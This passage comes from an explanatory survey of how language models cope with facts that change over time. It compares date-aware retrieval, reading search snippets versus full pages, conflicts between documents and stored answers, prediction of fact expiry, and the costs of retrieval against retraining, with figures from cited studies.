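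Without this term, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4.3 points on questions about one date and by 11.9 points on questions that need several sources, though the second drop amounts to only seven questions.

The formula measures how close an event is to the period, not whether a fact was true during that period. For the question about the richest person on 20 August 2025, the right answer is Elon Musk, who had regained the title 438 days earlier, on 8 June 2024. Ellison overtook him 21 days after the date in the question. The date term therefore gives Musk's record 0.02 and Ellison's 0.22, which favours the wrong answer. Chronos can still answer correctly because it retrieves four records at a time and puts them in order, so the model can identify who held the title in August. A score based on start and end dates would avoid the problem, but many sources don't record when a fact stopped being true.

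### Old pages in the search results

An old article about Mauricio Pochettino matches the question "Who is Tottenham's head coach?" as well as a new one about Roberto De Zerbi. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this matters. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, wrote 96,124 questions about facts that had changed, and built a search engine that held both current and earlier versions of the articles.

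| Ranking of results | Current page among the first five | Outdated page among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| By relevance only | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| By relevance and date | 70.2% | 49.5% |

Taking the date into account removed many outdated pages, but also some current ones. Old versions of the same article resemble the new version more than most old web pages would, so the problem may be less severe on the open web.

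One outdated passage is enough to cause errors even when the current one is also present. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of the questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly. After Ouyang and colleagues added an outdated passage, it answered 80.8% correctly and 14.6% wrongly, even though every passage had a date and the prompt told the model to prefer the most current information. Putting the newest passage first raised its correct answers to 88.0%. But the same order hurt Qwen2.5 7B, which answered 40.8% correctly with the newest passage first and 61.7% with it last.

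A rule that favours recent documents also treats all facts as if they aged at the same rate. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a cancer patient's records. If every record loses relevance over about 90 days, a genetic test result from 160 days ago ranks below blood pressure readings from 100 days ago, although the mutation is permanent and the readings are useless by then. The paper proposes learning how long each type of fact stays relevant.

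Marking facts as replaced works better than guessing from their age. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested a store of personal facts in which each fact had a key that let a newer version replace it. When the store used the keys, none of 1,200 prompts contained a replaced value. When it ignored them, 70.3% of prompts did, usually beside the current value. The difference is large, though the test made replaced values unusually common by revising 80% of the facts.

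If people will also ask about the past, a developer should keep the replaced facts and label them with the period they apply to. The article on Pochettino can mislead a model answering a question about today, but it is the best evidence for a question about 2018.

### Pages that the model finds but doesn't read

A model with live web search can still give an old answer because it reads only the results list. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and warnings on drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, with its own web search, then gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups identical search results.

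Search raised Luna's score on the open questions from 23.3% to 93.5%. But in more than half of its searches, Luna opened no page and relied on the short extracts under each result. On 8 August, it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, citing an old article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

With the same search results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. On sports questions, the open-weight models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time from snippets and 2.1% from pages opened and cited. The snippets explain much of this, since 72% of the sports searches returned a snippet naming the player's current club and 70% returned one naming the old club.

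Harder questions might lead a model both not to open pages and to make mistakes, so Walters and colleagues also put the right page in the prompt. They asked models to check 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. When Google's Gemma 4 31B had to search, it accepted 14 of the false claims and opened no page for any of them. With the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt, it accepted none.

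### When a document contradicts the stored answer

Models sometimes give an old answer even when the prompt contains the right document. In the same test, Qwen3 8B accepted 8 of 49 false claims with the Wikipedia page in its prompt. Walters and colleagues compared how the two clubs ranked at each layer of the model. In failed cases, the new club ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few.

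This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model's memory is hard to override. The prompts in the layer-by-layer test stated that the player belonged to the old club, so the page contradicted the prompt as well as anything the model remembered. And when given no evidence, Qwen3 8B had accepted only one of the 50 false claims.

Trusting documents too readily appears to be the bigger danger. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, four open models followed an up-to-date document 97–100% of the time. But an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even without an instruction to believe it. Telling the models to follow the document raised those figures to 66% and 75%. Many retrieval systems give a similar instruction to stop the model from making things up, but it also makes the model more likely to adopt outdated information.

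Changing only the date in a question had little effect on the answers when researchers asked about 50 old recommendations, once as of a date when each still applied and once as of a later date. When the prompt also included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This requires knowing the end date. Ranking newer documents higher reduced errors by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make the ranking favour outdated documents.

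### Has the stored answer expired?

Searching for every answer is wasteful, so a system needs some way of telling which stored answers may be out of date. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, as Elbadry and colleagues found. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, proposed predicting how long a fact of that kind usually lasts. They trained a small language model on facts with known durations, mostly from Wikidata, and used its predictions to lower the answering model's confidence:

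*c*′ = *c* · P(*d* ≥ *m*),

where *c* is the original confidence, *d* the predicted duration and *m* the time since the model's training data ended. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Thomas Frank coaches Tottenham. If four in five coaching spells last longer than the three months since its cutoff, its confidence drops to 72%. If only three in ten last two years, it drops to 27% by then.

The test used a model trained on answers from 2018 and 322 questions from *SituatedQA*, about half of which had new answers by 2021. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.265 to 0.131. A system told which answers had changed would have reached 0.116. The method shows which answers to doubt but doesn't correct them. It also ignores when a fact became true, so it lowers confidence in the name of a coach appointed a week before the cutoff as much as in the name of one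 who had already served for five years.

Zhang and Choi then let the system search only if the stored answer was at least 50% likely to have changed. It searched for 45.7% of the questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, compared with 19.6% when it always searched and 17.4% when it never did. These differences amount to only a few questions, and the models were weak by today's standards, but the system did at least as well as when it always searched, with less than half the searches.

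A simpler test is whether the answer can change at all. Pletenev and colleagues trained a classifier for this in seven languages, and it scored 0.91, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1. They also recorded when GPT-4o chose to search the web. Its choices correlated at 0.66 or more with whether the answer could change, and at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty they tried.

Knowing only whether an answer changes is often not enough, because one that changes hourly needs a search every time and one that changes every few years does not. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, March 2026) introduced RecencyQA, a dataset of 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". The dataset also labels whether each question's class depends on the situation. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within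 hours during the Games and then stays the same for years. Similarly, Tottenham's head coach can stay the same for years and then change twice in a few months.

About 28% of the questions depend on the situation in this way, and they are harder. Gemma 3 27B, the best model at picking the exact class, was right for 52% of all questions and within one class for 79%. When Piryani and colleagues gave it situation-dependent questions, each with two different descriptions of the circumstances, it chose the right class both times for only 14.8%. The labels came from another language model, and human annotators agreed with 76% of a sample, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. The study didn't test whether better labels lead to better decisions about when to search.

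A model may never have learned a fact, even one that hasn't changed, so predicting when facts expire isn't enough to decide when to search. When Pletenev and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the relevant text for real Google queries, its accuracy rose from 34% to 64% on questions whose answers change and from 40% to 66% on questions whose answers don't.

### Cost per question and cost per update

Retrieval adds computation to every question, because the model has to read the retrieved text. Training takes a lot of computation once, but adds little to each question afterward.

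The published cost of retrieval varies widely with the model and the amount of text. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) measured 5 to 12 cents per 1,000 questions with GPT-4o mini and five passages per question. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) reported an average of $1.30 per 1,000 questions with three passages and $2.00 with seven. Adding a document to the store costs almost nothing. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens, so indexing a 1,000-token article costs a hundredth of a cent.

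Putting facts into the weights is much slower. SYNAPSE, for example, needed nearly three minutes per fact to generate the text and train the model. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (2025) reports 88 seconds per document for a method that trains a small set of added weights for each one.

If an update costs *U* and retrieval adds *s* to the cost of each question, training becomes cheaper after

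*Q* = *U* / *s*

questions. Suppose an update costs $100. At 12 cents per 1,000 questions, it pays for itself after about 830,000 questions, and at $2.00 per 1,000, after 50,000. The real numbers would be higher, because the published figures cover the whole cost of answering and not just the part that retrieval adds. If the facts change again before that many questions have come in, retrieval is cheaper.

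The cost model in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* supports the same conclusion, since the fixed cost per question of either method falls as the number of questions grows. In a preliminary analysis, the time between updates mattered less than the choice of method and model and the number of requests per hour. However, none of these separate measurements and models compares the cost of both methods on the same changing facts at equal accuracy.

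### How to choose

| Consideration | Favours looking it up | Favours updating the weights | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the fact changes | Days to months | Years | No direct comparison by rate of change |
| How many facts change | A few, or hundreds of thousands | A limited set that many questions depend on | Retrieval beat finetuning and editing on 513 facts |
| Whether history matters | Sources have dates and the model may use its own memory | Training covers both old and new answers | Compared in *RAG or Learning?*, but with no old facts in the store |
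| Whether search is available | Yes, with reliable sources | No, or too slow | Many tests with and without search |
| Cost | Few questions between changes | Very many questions between changes | Each side separately |

Retrieval seems to stay accurate even when many facts change. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested it with 500,000 updates, and accuracy on the updated facts was about the same whether the model received one passage or 100. More passages did help with reworded and multi-step questions, but they required more computing for each answer. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) compared ways of correcting text that a model has processed in advance, and found that retrieval was the strongest method when there were many updates. That result depends on a nearly perfect search, since the one used ranked the right update first at every size tested.

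These considerations favour retrieval for the Tottenham post. The answer can change in weeks, a reliable source is easy to find, and one lookup costs a fraction of a cent. Vietnam's new provinces are a better case for training. The reform changed thousands of place names at once, the new map will probably last for years, and an assistant for Vietnamese users needs it whenever someone mentions an address.

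### The case for updating weights even with search

A model uses many facts that nobody asks it about. For example, Gemini 3 mistook real events for fiction while editing a newsletter, a task that didn't call for a search. A model might also write a program with an old version of a library or plan a trip under last year's visa rules. A search helps only if the model runs one, and its weights or instructions have to prompt it to check facts that might be wrong.

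Training can also match the accuracy of putting the text in the prompt, at least for short texts, as Tang and colleagues showed with Wikipedia passages. Training took a great deal of generated text, but a developer has to generate it only once, and every later prompt is shorter. The model also needs no connection, which matters on a phone, in a hospital that won't send questions to an outside service, or wherever a search would take too long.

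However, even a recently trained model needs good sources, because an outdated document can override a correct answer it learned in training, as often happened with GPT-5.5.

Many developers can retrain a model at intervals for facts that change slowly and have it search for the rest. It is less clear how much the retraining adds, because none of these studies compares an older and a newer version of one model with the same search tools. That comparison would show whether more recent knowledge helps a model decide when to search and which page to believe.
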